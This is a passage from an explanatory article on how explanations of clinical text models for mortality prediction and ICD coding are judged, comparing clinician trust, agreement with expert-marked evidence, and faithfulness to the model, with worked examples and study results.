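# How to judge explanations of clinical text models: clinician trust, agreement with medical knowledge, or faithfulness to the model

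## What clinical text models predict and how their outputs are explained

A clinical text model uses the notes that doctors and nurses write about a patient to predict, for example, a risk of death, a diagnosis or a billing code. Many models also show an explanation, usually highlighted words from the note or a few sentences of reasons. Researchers and hospitals judge these explanations by three standards: whether clinicians trust them, whether they match medical knowledge, and whether they reflect what drove the model's output. An explanation can meet one standard and fail another, so it means little to call an explanation good without naming the standard.

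### The records and the two main tasks

Much of the research uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of databases of de-identified patient records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version used in most of the older studies. That version covers 38,597 adults and 49,785 admissions between 2001 and 2012, all involving intensive care, and 11.5% of the admissions ended in death in the hospital. It contains notes, laboratory results and billing codes, and any researcher can get access after taking a course on research ethics and signing a data use agreement. The newer MIMIC-IV has a companion set of texts, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), with 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. A discharge summary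 is a long account of why the patient came in, what happened during the stay and what the patient should do next. The curators replaced each name or other identifying detail with three underscores.

Outcome prediction means forecasting what will happen to a patient from notes about their present state. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, wanted to make these forecasts at admission, when a warning is most useful. Public admission notes were scarce, so they created their own from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, keeping only the sections with information that staff would have on admission, such as the chief complaint, medical history and physical exam. This gave 48,745 notes of about 400 words each, from which models predicted death in hospital, diagnoses, procedures and length of stay.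 About 10% of the patients died. Some notes revealed the outcome with phrases like "patient deceased", and the team filtered those out.

Their best model scored 84.0 for predicting death, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means every patient who died got a higher predicted risk than every patient who survived. A far simpler model that used weighted counts of 200 words scored 79.2, so much of the predictive information comes from single words. The better model also had odd gaps, such as not treating a temperature above 105°F as a sign of higher risk.

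ICD coding happens at the end of a hospital stay. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives each diagnosis a code, related lists cover procedures, and hospitals need the codes for billing. The model takes a discharge summary and outputs all the codes that apply. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) used 8,921 codes in MIMIC-III, where a typical summary has about 16. The MIMIC-IV version in *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) has 122,279 summaries and 7,942 codes. The full American list has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes.

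Coding remains unsolved, and current systems fail on different kinds of codes. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, compared three designs using micro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong codes. A neural classifier trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.66 on common codes but 0.23 on rare ones. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) following a fixed sequence of steps scored 0.56 on rare codes but almost zero on injuries and their external causes, where the rules require several matching codes. When the same model could search the official code books freely, its scores on injuries and external causes rose to between 0.28 and 0.36.

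The two tasks need different kinds of explanation. As van Aken and colleagues point out, a coding model mostly extracts diseases that the text already states, while an outcome model has to infer the outcome from symptoms and history. An expert can usually point to the sentence that justifies a code for kidney stones. A predicted 30% risk of death can't be traced to one sentence, because it depends on age, past illnesses and findings scattered through the note. However, billing codes are less reliable labels than death. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, found that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III were missing from up to 35% of the cases that should have had them. Some of a coding model's "errors" will therefore be correct codes that the hospital's coders left out.

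### How each kind of explanation is made

Explanation methods differ in how much information they use from the predicting model. Attention weights and gradient scores use its internal numbers, while LIME and the general form of SHAP need only its outputs. Retrieved patients and written rationales, as researchers usually build them, use only the predicted label, without the model's internals or any record of how its output changes when the note changes.

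**Attention weights.** A neural network turns a note into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position in the text. In the coding model of Mullenbach and colleagues, the vector h_n summarises a short window of words at position n. For every code the model has also learned a vector u, and the product h_n · u measures how well that window fits the code. A standard function called softmax turns the products into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

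α_n = exp(h_n · u) / Σ_m exp(h_m · u)

The model averages the vectors h_n using these weights and computes the probability of the code from that average. To explain the code, the system shows the stretch of text with the largest weight. For "aneurysm of other visceral artery", it showed a passage about closing off a pseudoaneurysm in a branch of the hepatic artery, which a physician rated informative.

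Transformers, a newer type of model, have many layers of attention, so someone has to choose which weights to display. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) built four kinds of explanation for a single model of in-hospital death. For one of them, they took the attention weights of a summary position in the network and highlighted the top 30% of words. Attention weights are part of the model's calculation, but researchers dispute whether a large weight means a large influence on the output.

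**Gradient scores.** A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as an input number changes. Software computes it by working backwards through the network, which requires full access to the model. A common method multiplies each word's vector by its gradient and reduces the result to one score per word. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of explanations in ICD coding, uses a variant called AttInGrad that multiplies this score by the word's attention weight.

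Plain gradients have a known blind spot. If a model is already at 0.99, a small change to a decisive word may barely move the output, and the word gets a score near zero. Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline input x′, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and adding up the gradients on the way:

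score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here f is the model's output and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the real input and the baseline. They do not show how words combine to affect the output, a limit noted in the 2017 paper.

**Word removal: LIME and SHAP.** LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It makes many copies of the note with random words deleted, runs the model on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model g, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, by minimising

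Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that stay close to the original, and g may use only a limited number of words. The amounts in g become the highlights. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

Hospital notes are a hard case for this method. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, applied LIME to a model that predicts from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries whether a kidney-stone patient will have a long stay. The most frequent words among the ten top-scoring words from each of 20 summaries included "no", "and", "Your" and underscores, which are probably left by de-identification. Scoring words one at a time also splits up phrases such as "chronic kidney disease". Miok and colleagues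 treat all this as a weakness of LIME. It could also be a weakness of the classifier, if it really does respond to "no" and underscores, but a list of highlighted words isn't enough to tell. The altered notes are also often unreadable. Of 500 altered versions of one made-up note, 86 still got a probability above 0.75 for a long stay.

SHAP also compares outputs with and without each word, but it shares out the credit by a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of word i as

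φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where M is the number of words and S runs over every subset of the other words. In effect, the method adds the words in every possible order and averages how much the output rises when word i arrives. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.10 with neither "septic" nor "hypotensive" in the note, 0.30 with "septic" alone, 0.20 with "hypotensive" alone and 0.60 with both. "Septic" adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so it scores 0.30. "Hypotensive" scores 0.20 by the same reasoning, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.50.

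A 400-word note has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of words, so nobody computes its Shapley values exactly. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of altered inputs and needs only the model's outputs. Deep SHAP is faster on neural networks because it passes scores backwards through the layers, but this requires access to the model's internals. A hospital that rents a language model over the internet often gets only its outputs, in which case it cannot use attention, gradients or Deep SHAP.

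Hou and Wang explain a prediction by showing similar patients. They trained a separate network to turn admission notes into vectors that place similar patients close together. For a new patient, the system finds the three nearest patients in the training data who had the outcome the model predicted, and displays their notes with matching medical terms in colour. If the model predicts death, the clinician sees three people who died, even if the most similar patient went home. This selection makes the display persuasive but reveals almost nothing about how the model that predicts death reached its prediction.

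To produce written rationales, Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 six example notes with their true outcomes, then the new note, and asked for the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome. That outcome was the only information GPT-4 received about the model that predicted death. If the hospital swapped in a different model that predicted the same outcome, GPT-4 would get the same input and would have no basis for giving different reasons. When one language model both makes the prediction and writes the reasons, as a coding system built on a language model can do, the reasons come from the network that made the prediction. But they are still generated text, and whether they describe the computation behind the answer is an empirical question.

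Researchers have built these explanations far more often than they have checked them. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers published from 2018 to 2022. Attention was the most common method, with 11 papers, while LIME and SHAP had three each. Only three of the 42 papers included a dedicated evaluation of their explanations, and each used a different method. Developers inspected the explanations in one, clinicians inspected them in another, and the third computed a numerical index. The review stops just before language-model rationales became common, so it cannot show whether evaluation has improved since.

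### Three standards for judging an explanation

Clinician trust is the degree to which clinicians say they believe a system or act on its output. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Surveys can measure stated trust, and experiments can measure whether clinicians act on the output. More trust is not always better, because a clinician can trust a model that is wrong. Appropriate reliance is the stricter goal, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

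Agreement with medical knowledge is how well an explanation matches the evidence that medical experts would cite for the prediction. Researchers measure it by asking experts to mark evidence spans, the parts of a note that support a code or diagnosis, and counting how much the explanation overlaps with them. If an expert marks ten words and the system highlights eight, including six that the expert marked, then 75% of the highlighted words match the expert's and they cover 60% of the evidence.

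Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what drove the model's output, regardless of what experts think of it. If a model predicts death from the name of the ward, a faithful explanation highlights that name. Most tests of faithfulness remove the highlighted words, or keep only those words, and measure how the output changes.

In this literature, "plausibility" can mean that an explanation convinces its reader or that it matches expert evidence. *DARE* (2023), a study of explanations for biomedical text, does not separate the two meanings. It quotes a definition based on alignment "with the user's understanding", then refers to what domain experts find convincing. The distinction matters because a fluent explanation may persuade a tired junior doctor while citing the wrong finding. When a study reports high plausibility, readers therefore have to check whether it measured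 something close to clinician trust or agreement with medical knowledge.

"Faithful" has a second meaning. In research on automatic summaries of notes, a faithful summary is one that is true to the note and contains no invented drugs or diagnoses. This differs from faithfulness to a model, because a rationale can quote a laboratory value correctly from the note even though the value had no effect on the prediction.

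### An invented note

A progress note from a patient's fourth day in intensive care might record that the patient is intubated, with a breathing tube connected to a ventilator, and has a blood lactate level of 6.1. That is roughly three times the upper limit of normal and a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. The note might also mention a chaplain's visit and a family meeting. From this note, a model estimates the patient's risk of death at 0.82. Explanation A highlights "intubated" and "lactate 6.1", while explanation B highlights "chaplain visited" and "family meeting".

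Most clinicians would probably choose A immediately, and a textbook would support it. But B could plausibly describe how the model works. Staff often call a chaplain or gather the family when they already expect a death, so words about these events may predict death very well in the training data. Van Aken and colleagues avoided progress notes partly because they contain traces of the staff's decisions. The lactate value may never have reached the model. Mullenbach and colleagues deleted every token without a letter before training their coding model, and the same step here would keep "lactate" but delete "6.1".

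Which explanation is better?

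## The case for clinician trust

Someone who judges explanations by clinician trust would pick explanation A. A doctor who sees "intubated" and "lactate 6.1" can repeat the lactate test, check the ventilator and describe the concern to a colleague. The same doctor would probably ignore a warning that cited a chaplain's visit, even if that visit drove the model's output, and a warning that everyone ignores doesn't help the patient.

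### Why acceptance by clinicians matters

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two hospital deployments, one to prevent blood clots in hospitalised children and the other for emergency department triage. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change.

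Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, argue that the people who use a model will decide whether it lasts in practice. They interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, and asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables drove the alarm so that they could compare those variables with their own view.

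Tonekaboni and colleagues judge explanations by what a clinician can do with them. By that standard, even a perfectly faithful explanation showing that a model relies heavily on age is useless if staff would respond the same way whatever the patient's age.

Developers also can't work out what clinicians need without asking them. The Toronto clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis but had no time to look at such cases in an emergency. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up of a risk tool to 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina. One clinician could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load and wanted something to act on instead. Others said that a useful model would have to consider homelessness and insurance. Neither comparing highlights with a textbook nor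 deleting words from the model's input would have revealed these needs.

### How clinicians come to trust a model

In interviews, clinicians tend to put accurate predictions ahead of good explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses two cases in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. Each alert came with two lists of contributing factors, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that triggered the alarm, and the second left it out. The clinicians were not greatly concerned, because either list would lead them to examine the patient. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen how well it performs.

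This fits the view that an explanation should mainly prompt the right action. But the researchers had chosen only correct alerts, so the interviews could not show whether either list would have helped anyone spot a false alert.

Clinicians also trust a model more when its output matches their own judgment. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a model that recommends a treatment from questionnaire answers. One of them said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then wondered whether both might be wrong. The researchers had not given the psychologists any accuracy figures, so agreement was much of the evidence they had. All five considered it a serious limitation that the model could not process what patients had written in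 their own words.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) similarly reports that many cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts because the factors matched their clinical experience, though one clinician did not know what a SHAP value was. A physician in the HIV study would open an explanation only if the prediction conflicted with their judgement. A wrong explanation could do the most harm in that situation, because it might lead the physician to abandon a correct view.

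### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a two-question scale that covers whether people trust a system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Many longer scales derive from a 12-item checklist that, according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), covers topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity. It isn't always clear what the answers mean. For example, one scale for trust in medical diagnostic instruments had questions only about the health care provider. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) adds that most studies of trust in AI do not report how reliable or valid their questionnaires are.

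People can also give high trust ratings on little evidence. In the HIV study, the statement "This system is trustworthy" scored an average of 3.88 out of 5, even though the researchers had told participants that the risk levels on the screen were placeholders and did not come from a running model. In a survey for *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a paper on detecting abnormal heart rhythms, 11 out of 12 cardiologists agreed that the system's reports increase trust. The paper treats this as strong validation of its explanations, but the survey did not test whether the reports described the model correctly.

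Researchers can measure clinicians' stated preference by asking them to rank several explanations, but the ranking doesn't show why they prefer one. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one input at a time. Members of the public and medical students reported more trust in Occlusion-1. Once the researchers controlled for format, the only remaining difference was that the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the chart version of SHAP. Participants seem to have preferred text, regardless of which method produced the explanation.

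**Weight of advice.** This measures behaviour. A clinician gives an answer, sees the model's answer and may then revise their own:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of death at 20%, the model predicts 60%, and the doctor moves to 50%. The weight of advice is the doctor's 30-point shift divided by the initial 40-point gap, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the doctor ignored the model, and 1 means that the doctor adopted its estimate. The measure is undefined if the two agree from the start, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's estimate was any good.

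Studies of behaviour are less common than studies of opinion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies, of which 28 reported a rise in self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and 11 reported a positive change in what clinicians did.

### Four explanations of one mortality model

Hou and Wang provide the most direct evidence about clinical text models. They recruited 32 American clinicians through a freelancing website. Registered nurses and nurse practitioners made up 78% of the group, and only three participants were physicians. Each participant saw four explanations of predictions from admission notes: LIME highlights, attention highlights, similar patients and a written rationale from GPT-4. Participants rated how understandable, reasonable and useful each explanation was, then ranked all four.

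Fifteen participants ranked written rationales first, 12 ranked LIME first and nobody ranked attention highlights first. Nobody rated the rationales negatively on whether they were understandable or reasonable, and 18 participants said the rationales increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Participants often said LIME's highlights matched their own thinking. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some were annoyed to see words such as "of" and "with" marked as important.

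Explanations that showed similar patients were the least popular choice for use in real clinical settings, but they and written rationales did best on the question about increasing trust. Hou and Wang suggest that past cases feel like evidence to clinicians because clinicians rely on them in their own work.

This result is a serious problem for using trust as a standard. The explanation participants preferred came from GPT-4, which had no access to the predicting model, so they were judging how well it could argue about an outcome it was given. GPT-4 would have received the same request if the prediction had been wrong, or if the predicted risk had been 55% instead of 95%. This fails Tonekaboni and colleagues' requirement that a change in the model's prediction should noticeably change the explanation.

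Hou and Wang also checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This is reasonable in a comparison of formats, but it removes the mistakes most likely to put clinicians off, so the ratings describe each kind of explanation only when it has no obvious errors.

The ratings also could not measure how good the model was. It classified about 88% of the test patients correctly, while a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been right for about 90%, because only 1,025 of the 9,822 died. The model is still more useful than that rule, which would miss every death, but a clinician deciding how far to trust the model would want to know both figures. The survey did not test whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

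The low trust ratings for attention highlights are as hard to interpret as the filler words that LIME picked out of discharge summaries. If the model did rely on words like "of", it was sensible for participants to distrust the model itself, but trust ratings alone can't show whether it did. The ratings also don't show that clinicians dislike explanations with access to the model, since LIME uses the model's outputs and came a close second.

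### Whether explanations increase trust

A 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* measured the opinions and behaviour of 63 doctors, from residents to senior faculty, who used a decision support system in three versions. One showed only the result, another added a SHAP explanation, and the third added both a SHAP explanation and a clinical interpretation.

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
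|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Trust score, surgical departments | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Usability out of 100, all doctors | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The experiment is good evidence that explanations can change what doctors do, and that they have more effect when someone translates them into clinical terms. Faculty members gave the model's advice more than twice as much weight with the full explanation as with the result alone. However, trust can rise without a matching change in behaviour. The surgical doctors' trust scores rose clearly, but the weight they gave to advice changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. With only 20 doctors in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Neither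 trust scores nor weight of advice measures whether the doctors' decisions improved.

Results from other studies are more mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 publications for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) and found ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase. Two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation, and the other three found no effect or reached no conclusion. Seven used medical images and three used tables of data, so none tested a model that reads notes. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in every study.

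Trust also meant different things across the ten studies. In some, clinicians rated their trust. One used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a stand-in, and another measured 295 physicians' intention to use AI. In that last study, physicians who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust them. This link between two opinions doesn't show that adding an explanation would raise trust.

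In one X-ray study in the review, marks on the images helped physicians without specialist radiology training make more accurate diagnoses. The marks had no meaningful effect on the physicians' confidence in those diagnoses, and explanations had little or no effect on trust. Evaluators who measured only trust would have concluded that a helpful explanation had failed.

### Misplaced trust and appropriate reliance

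The main objection to this standard is that clinicians can trust a model that is wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) points out that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable. If developers choose the explanation clinicians trust most, they may end up with one that makes errors harder to notice. Researchers have tested this risk with deliberately wrong or biased models.

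Defenders of the standard can reply that they want clinicians' trust to be appropriate, not as high as possible. Tonekaboni and colleagues define explainability partly by whether it helps clinicians to calibrate their trust, and Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust". If the goal is appropriate reliance, a good explanation should lower clinicians' trust when the advice is incorrect, and Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which explanations did so.

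This is a much better goal, but clinicians' reactions alone can no longer measure it. In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska tested explanations for a system that sorts COVID-19 patients into those to discharge and those to admit. Clinicians complied with its predictions 86% of the time, although only 50% of the cases were correctly classified. If both figures describe the same cases, then out of every 100 predictions, 50 were wrong and clinicians rejected only 14, so they followed at least 36 wrong ones. If the system had been right 95 times out of 100, the same compliance rate would have meant rejecting at least nine correct predictions. A compliance rate of 86% can therefore be far too high or somewhat too low, depending on the model's accuracy.

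It can be hard to tell whether a clinical text model is right. An expert can check its billing codes by rereading the note, though the hospital's own codes are an unreliable standard for comparison. One patient's outcome rarely shows whether a predicted risk of death was right, because a 30% risk is consistent with both survival and death. Researchers have to check whether about 30 in every 100 patients with that predicted risk die. Treatment complicates this check, because a correct warning can look like a false alarm if staff act on it and the patient survives.

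Few studies collect the data this would require. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. Even excellent accuracy figures show only how often the model is right overall. A doctor deciding whether to follow a particular prediction can't wait for the outcome, but can compare the model's stated reasons with medical knowledge.

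## The case for agreement with medical knowledge

Comparing a model's reasons with medical knowledge is easiest in billing, because written rules already define what counts as evidence. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) explains that American coders may take an ICD-10 code only from a document that records a face-to-face visit with an approved provider. Progress notes and consultations qualify, but nursing notes do not, and a procedure code has to come from the procedure note. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a coding system that applies similar rules automatically. It looks for text that supports each code, rejects diagnoses that the note rules out with a phrase such as "negative for", and checks that the patient has the condition now. It also rejects pairs of codes that ICD-10 does not allow together.

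An evaluator can apply the same rules to an explanation. If a model suggests a pneumonia code and highlights "no evidence of pneumonia", the explanation fails, even if clinicians like the system.

### Checking the note and spotting shortcuts

Medical coders may have to search thousands of words and choose from more than 140,000 codes, according to *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024). When software suggests a code, coders still have to find the evidence for it in the note, which is faster if the software highlights the right words. In one example, the model suggests a code for acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and the note contains the words "MSSA endocarditis". A coder who sees those words can accept the code without knowing how the model works, and an auditor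 can repeat the check a year later. Neither can use the note to check whether a doctor's trust in the model was justified.

Medical knowledge can also reveal a model's shortcuts. In the invented note, a doctor would immediately notice that "chaplain visited" is not a medical reason for a high risk of death. The developers could then ask how well the model would work in a hospital that has no chaplain, or early in a stay before anyone has called one. They would not see the problem in accuracy figures from the original hospital, because the shortcut works there.

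*The Anatomy of Evidence* reports milder cases in real coding models. For a depressive disorder, the models highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". They highlighted the antiviral "acyclovir" as evidence for shingles, and "ACE", from the blood pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors, as evidence for hypertension. Doctors also prescribe ACE inhibitors for heart failure, so a model that relies on the drug's name could add a hypertension code for a patient without hypertension.

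### Asking experts to rate highlights

The simplest way to measure agreement is to show experts the highlights and ask for a rating. Mullenbach and colleagues did this for CAML, their 2018 coding model. They drew 100 predicted codes at random and showed a physician each code, its official description and the snippets that four methods had picked from the note, without naming the methods. Each snippet consisted of the four consecutive words that the method scored highest, plus five words on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark the best ones as highly informative.

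| Method that picked the snippet | Informative, out of 100 | Highly informative, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Neural network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The description method searched the note for the four words most similar to the code's official description, without using CAML. The physician liked its snippets about as much as CAML's. The comparison favoured the description method, as Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because they left out the roughly 12% of test cases where nothing in the note matched the description. Counting these as failures would lower its score to roughly 42, still level with logistic regression. The method also makes mistakes that no physician would make. For "systolic heart failure", it picked a passage saying that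 the systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery was normal.

One physician's opinion of 100 codes is weak evidence, and it has proved hard to reproduce. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, obtained the original ratings, but the files no longer showed which method had picked which snippet. They rebuilt the methods and matched the snippets to them as well as they could. CAML's score rose from 46 to 54, ahead of the description method, and the plain neural network's rose from 36 to 46, ahead of logistic regression. They also trained a classifier to imitate the physician and score new explanations. It was right about 67% of the snippets held back for testing, which is too inaccurate to settle small differences between methods.

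Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, ran a much larger study, with 3,813 predicted codes and two snippets for each. One snippet came from the attention weights of an accurate coding model, and the other from a set of simple linear models trained to imitate it. Six certified coders found 62% of the attention snippets informative or highly informative, but only 9% of the linear models' snippets. Two annotators with no coding experience, who followed the same instructions, accepted 80% of the attention snippets and 57% of the linear models' snippets.

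The choice of raters therefore matters. The lay annotators accepted more than half of the linear models' snippets, while the professionals rejected nine out of ten. In one example, the code was for tooth decay and the attention snippet included "multiple dental extractions". A lay reader might take this as proof of decay, but a strict coder could object that dentists also remove teeth for other reasons. If raters can't check a snippet, the study may end up measuring how convincing it sounds to them.

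### Counting overlap with marked evidence

Ratings are expensive because experts have to read the output of every new system. If they mark the evidence in a set of notes once, a program can score any number of systems against their marks. *DARE* argued in 2023 that research on text explanations had neglected plausibility in favour of faithfulness. *The Anatomy of Evidence* says researchers evaluated coding explanations the way they did partly because almost no clinical notes came with marked evidence.

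The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted items that match the expert's) with recall (the share of the expert's items that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result depends on what counts as a match. Cheng and colleagues use four rules. Exact token matching gives credit for a highlighted word, or part of a word, only if the expert marked it at that place in the note. Position-independent token matching accepts the same word anywhere. Exact span matching requires exactly the stretch of words that the expert marked, at the same place. Position-independent span matching requires the same stretch but accepts it anywhere.

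Suppose a note mentions atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in both the medical history and the final diagnosis. The expert marks "atrial fibrillation" in the history. The model highlights the same words in the diagnosis, and "warfarin", a blood thinner, in the medication list.

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Position-independent token | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |
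| Exact span | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Position-independent span | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |

For position-independent tokens, the calculation is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80. A coder would probably be happy with this highlight, yet exact matching scores it zero. Ignoring position also has a drawback, because "hr" can mean "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

### MDACE and its missing marks

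MDACE, which Cheng and colleagues built from part of MIMIC-III, was the first public set of clinical notes with marked evidence for billing codes. Two professional coders who specialized in hospital stays marked 3,934 evidence spans in 302 charts, and two who specialized in professional fees, which are billed under separate rules, marked 5,563 in 52 charts. They coded each chart from scratch, as they would in their jobs, but could consult the hospital's original codes. The average span is about two words long.

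The fee specialists marked far more evidence per chart, partly because they were told to mark all the evidence for each code. The hospital specialists had to mark only enough to justify each code, which is how coders normally work, since looking for a second mention of a diagnosis wastes time.

Exact matching on the hospital charts, the larger set, therefore counts some good highlights as errors. If a note mentions hypertension several times, the coder may have marked only the first mention, as Edin and colleagues point out, and a highlight on any other mention is then scored as wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested a model on both sets. When they ignored position, its token F1 rose from 37.2 to 52.5 on the hospital charts, but only from 36.5 to 41.4 on the fee charts, where the coders had tried to mark everything. The two sets differ in other ways, but much of the model's apparent disagreement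 with the hospital coders seems to have been about which mention to mark. Partly for this reason, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, annotated a newer set of MIMIC-IV notes more fully.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Cheng and colleagues had both members of each team annotate the same three charts and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The hospital coders scored 0.53 and the fee coders 0.24. Some coders had marked the same evidence in different places, some had skipped codes that don't affect the bill, and one fee coder was inexperienced. After the coders discussed their differences and a supervisor settled any that remained, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Coders can therefore largely agree on acceptable evidence after discussion, but they may still mark different words when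 working independently. A model can't reasonably be expected to match a coder's marks better than another coder would.

### How closely current systems match the coders

*The Anatomy of Evidence* compares the words highlighted by two strong coding models with the evidence hospital coders marked in 61 discharge summaries, 586 spans in total. Only one of the models was trained on marked evidence. It did better, highlighting at least one of the coder's words in about 80% of cases. Exact matches were much less common and tended to involve well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis".

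The researchers argue that an exact match is often unnecessary, because a highlight only has to bring the coder to the right part of the note. They also counted "proximate" matches, in which the model highlights at least one word of every marked passage and any other highlighted words lie within ten tokens. When they read the cases with no overlap, they found that in about half of them the model had highlighted words with the same meaning as the coder's. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged this from the highlighted words alone, so the figure is rough. If it is correct, the better model's highlights neither overlapped with the coder's nor matched their meaning in only about one case in ten.

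This result is encouraging for anyone who wants help finding evidence, but the test covered only codes that the human coders had assigned. The better model would have predicted only 374 of these 586 codes, so more than a third of the highlights were for codes it would not have shown to a user. The test also left out every code that the model predicted wrongly. Reviewers most need good highlights for those codes, but overlap scores can't assess them because the coders had marked no evidence to compare them with.

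### Why disagreement is hard to interpret

Highlights can overlap poorly with expert evidence for several reasons, and the overlap score alone does not distinguish between them. The explanation method may have picked words that the model hardly used. The model may have relied on the wrong words, in which case the highlights correctly show a fault in the model. Or the experts may have left good evidence unmarked.

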